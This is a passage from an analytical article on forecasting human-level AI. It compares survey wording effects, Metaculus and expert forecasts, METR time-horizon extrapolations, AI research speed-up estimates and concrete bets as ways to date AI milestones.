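A better comparison puts differently worded questions to people from the same group. AI Impacts does this by asking some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. Both sets come from the same pool, so one should not be much more optimistic than the other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reports the results for 2022 and 2023.

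| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the latest survey, the question's wording changed the forecast date by 56 years. The date for every task moved by only five years between the last two surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters answered an identical question about AGI, and their dates differed by three years.

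A later forecast date for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation. In the discussion of *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, one commenter expects a short delay because of costs, laws and perhaps a preference for human workers. But the definition already includes cost, and AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt.

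According to Portfolio, the survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large. The order of the questions may contribute. Before answering the version about occupations, respondents estimate dates for several particular jobs and name one they expect to be among the last that machines can take over, which may draw their attention to the hardest cases. The 56-year gap shows that wording strongly affects people's answers, but it does not establish that one milestone really lies 56 years beyond the other.

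The two Metaculus questions differ by only 38 months, although only one requires a robot to build a model car. Changes of opinion have also moved these dates. In June 2026, Metaculus put weakly general AI in June 2028, almost ten months later than in October. A March 2026 copy of the general AI question on the Longterm Wiki gives September 2032, 22 months later than in October. A precise definition therefore does not keep the date stable, but it makes clear that the forecasters have changed their minds about AI and not about the question.

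Forecasts can be inconsistent with each other even when their terms are precisely defined. Metaculus users expect superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI after 28.1 months. Adding this to September 2027, their forecast date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before they expect general AI. This is not strictly a contradiction, since medians do not add up exactly and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, combining these forecasts into a timetable would be unwise.

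Even when one group answers one question, the date depends on how researchers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that AI Impacts' respondents give probabilities for certain years, or years for certain probabilities. An analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and has a median of 2032, while another gives 10% by 2040 and has a median of 2100. Averaging their probabilities gives 50% by 2040, which makes 2040 the combined median, but averaging their medians gives 2066.

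Real disagreement still matters a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The experts were answering the same questions, so better definitions alone would not have removed either part.

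### How long until AI can do a year's work?

A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose a threshold and a rate of progress, and time horizons clearly show how much each choice matters. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours of skilled human work.

Suppose human-level AI requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon has to double log₂ 125 ≈ 7.0 times. Three working years, or 6,000 hours, would require log₂ 375 ≈ 8.6 doublings. The wait is the number of doublings times the time each one takes. The table uses METR's fastest and slowest doubling-time estimates from January 2026, along with four months, which is close to several later estimates.

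| Doubling time | Wait for one year | Date, from May 2026 | Wait for three years | Date, from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | January 2028 | 25 months | June 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 | 34 months | March 2029 |
| 196 days | 45 months | February 2030 | 55 months | December 2030 |

The required horizon affects the forecast date less than the doubling time does. Tripling the horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, or 5 to 10 months, while going from the fastest doubling time to the slowest adds at least two years. Two people who disagree about whether human-level AI needs a one-year or a three-year horizon could still have similar forecasts.

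The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, each wait would be shorter by one doubling time, or three to six months.

The required success rate has a larger effect. Mythos had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 9.3 doublings, or 37 months at four months per doubling, compared with 28 months for the 50% horizon. An employer who needs an 80% success rate would wait nine months longer than the table suggests, with the same model and tests.

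All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays fixed. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. If each took 10% more time, they would take 38 months. In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the forecast would be an unlimited horizon by late 2029. METR's series of measurements is too short to rule out such a mild acceleration or slowdown.

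A fixed threshold is also an assumption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite horizon does.

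Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast revision earlier in the year shows the effect of this uncertainty. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

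A simple extrapolation can separate the two changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in METR's data. Extrapolating from its release in February 2026 gives the following waits.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 68 months | 49 months |
| One working year | 59 months | 43 months |

Changing only the required horizon shortens the first wait by 9 months, and changing only the doubling time shortens it by 19 months. Kokotajlo's own date is earlier than all four, partly because in his model AI systems can speed up AI research.

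Assumptions about this speed-up can move dates even more. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research in 2027. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A large part of the change came from assuming AI would speed up research less before that point. The group had not changed its definition of human-level AI or found a new way to measure cognition.

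### How accurate have past forecasts been?

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. The forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 competition had also underestimated the progress of language models.

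The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel seems to have the same problem. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published its 3.1-hour estimate for Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast and was only 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

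Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would have reached more than six hours by December. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes only 1.4 more doublings, which would take until late 2026 if each took four months, or early 2027 if each took 196 days. Most experts were therefore expecting a sharp slowdown, or had not extended the trend at all.

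FrontierMath shows how quickly a difficult benchmark can stop being useful. When Epoch AI released its hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and later solved the only problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its release.

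The two scores are not exactly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a corrected version with 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those corrections could not account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they show that even a test with definite answers can be faulty. Errors in the answer key alone might have made a forecast of 97% on the original version wrong.

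Forecasts have also sometimes been too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that Metaculus users once expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had expected in early 2020. Metaculus's question was still open in October 2026.

The question's criteria may contribute to a later forecast date, even if AI progresses as fast as the forecasters expected. The four-task version of the question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. A language model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, probably includes more than that, so the model might not qualify however well it does in mathematics. Somebody also has to show that one system can do all four tasks, including playing a video game from 1984, which companies have little reason to train their best models to do.

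This record supports forecasts of faster progress on benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about human-level AI. Experts who underestimate test scores could still be right that high scores will not quickly lead to a machine that outperforms professionals in every office job. Nobody can check that against resolved forecasts yet, because those covered only a few years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, finds that all five have moved their dates earlier and that none seems especially reliable.

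### Can forecasters do without a measure of cognition?

If nobody can measure cognition, a date for human-level AI might mean very little. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, makes a similar point about the term AGI in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on an article in The Guardian. He says the term made sense when AI systems could only do things like play chess or Go, but means less now that they are already fairly general.

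Researchers disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. 22.3% said that AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but all of these researchers could read about the same AI systems. They probably disagreed about which tasks count and how well a system has to do them, and no new benchmark score would settle that.

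Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting an observable event. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten named tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Brundage needs a 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even, so the terms imply a precise and confident forecast that doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence.

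The bet still requires judgement, because one of the tasks is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and a panel of judges will decide whether an AI has done so. But the judges only have to rule on particular pieces of work, which is much easier than deciding whether a machine thinks as well as a person. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but someone could reject that claim and still accept the result of the bet.

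A vague forecast can sometimes be made checkable by translating it into more concrete predictions. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translates this forecast in that way and explains why its author doubts the resulting predictions.

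Revenue and working speed are easier to measure. They have equal units and a true zero, and companies already track them. Lifland and colleagues use both in their newer methods, but prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and extend the trend in what remains. Suppose that AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and that the remaining 0.5 doubles every six months. The remainder would reach 4 after 18 months and 8 after 24, which correspond to uplifts of 5 and 9. The forecaster still has to decide which uplift corresponds to an automated coder, but in this example choosing 9 instead of 5 delays the date by only six months.

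Companies also publish figures on AI's share of their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents did 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday. These figures show how companies work, but they don't measure research ability. If an agent's workday were worth a tenth of a person's, 5.7 agent workdays would add 57% to the person's output, not 570%. An engineer whose AI writes 90% of the code may still make most of the important decisions.

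The newest forecasts depend on the speed of research as a whole. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the AI 2027 scenario had placed five months later. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly an AI that a company would rather use alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%.

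METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A milestone three years away at the old pace would take 18 months at twice that pace, 28 months at 1.3 times and 12 months at three times. Uncertainty about the speed-up alone therefore gives a 16-month range of dates, even if the speed-up stays constant and everyone accepts the milestone.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people are reacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier, and he points out that they often give dates for different milestones. His disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is easy to interpret because both forecasts are for the same milestone.

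These definitions depend on what a company would prefer, so they don't require a measure of cognition. That makes them clearer than "human-level AI", but no company is likely to fire all its researchers just to settle a forecast, so outsiders would have to judge from staffing, spending and the speed of research. The threshold for an automated coder is also lower than it may seem. Suppose a company could produce 60 units of software a year with AI alone, 50 with engineers alone and 100 with both. If it had to give up one, it would give up its engineers, so it would have reached the milestone even though the engineers still add 40 units.

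A superhuman AI researcher might lack abilities that a broader definition of human-level AI requires, such as assembling a model car, but its arrival could still bring that broader milestone closer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that AI will automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and presents preliminary evidence that this could compress years of progress into months. If it does, the gaps between the milestones would shrink, and the choice of definition would move the forecast date much less than it does in today's surveys.
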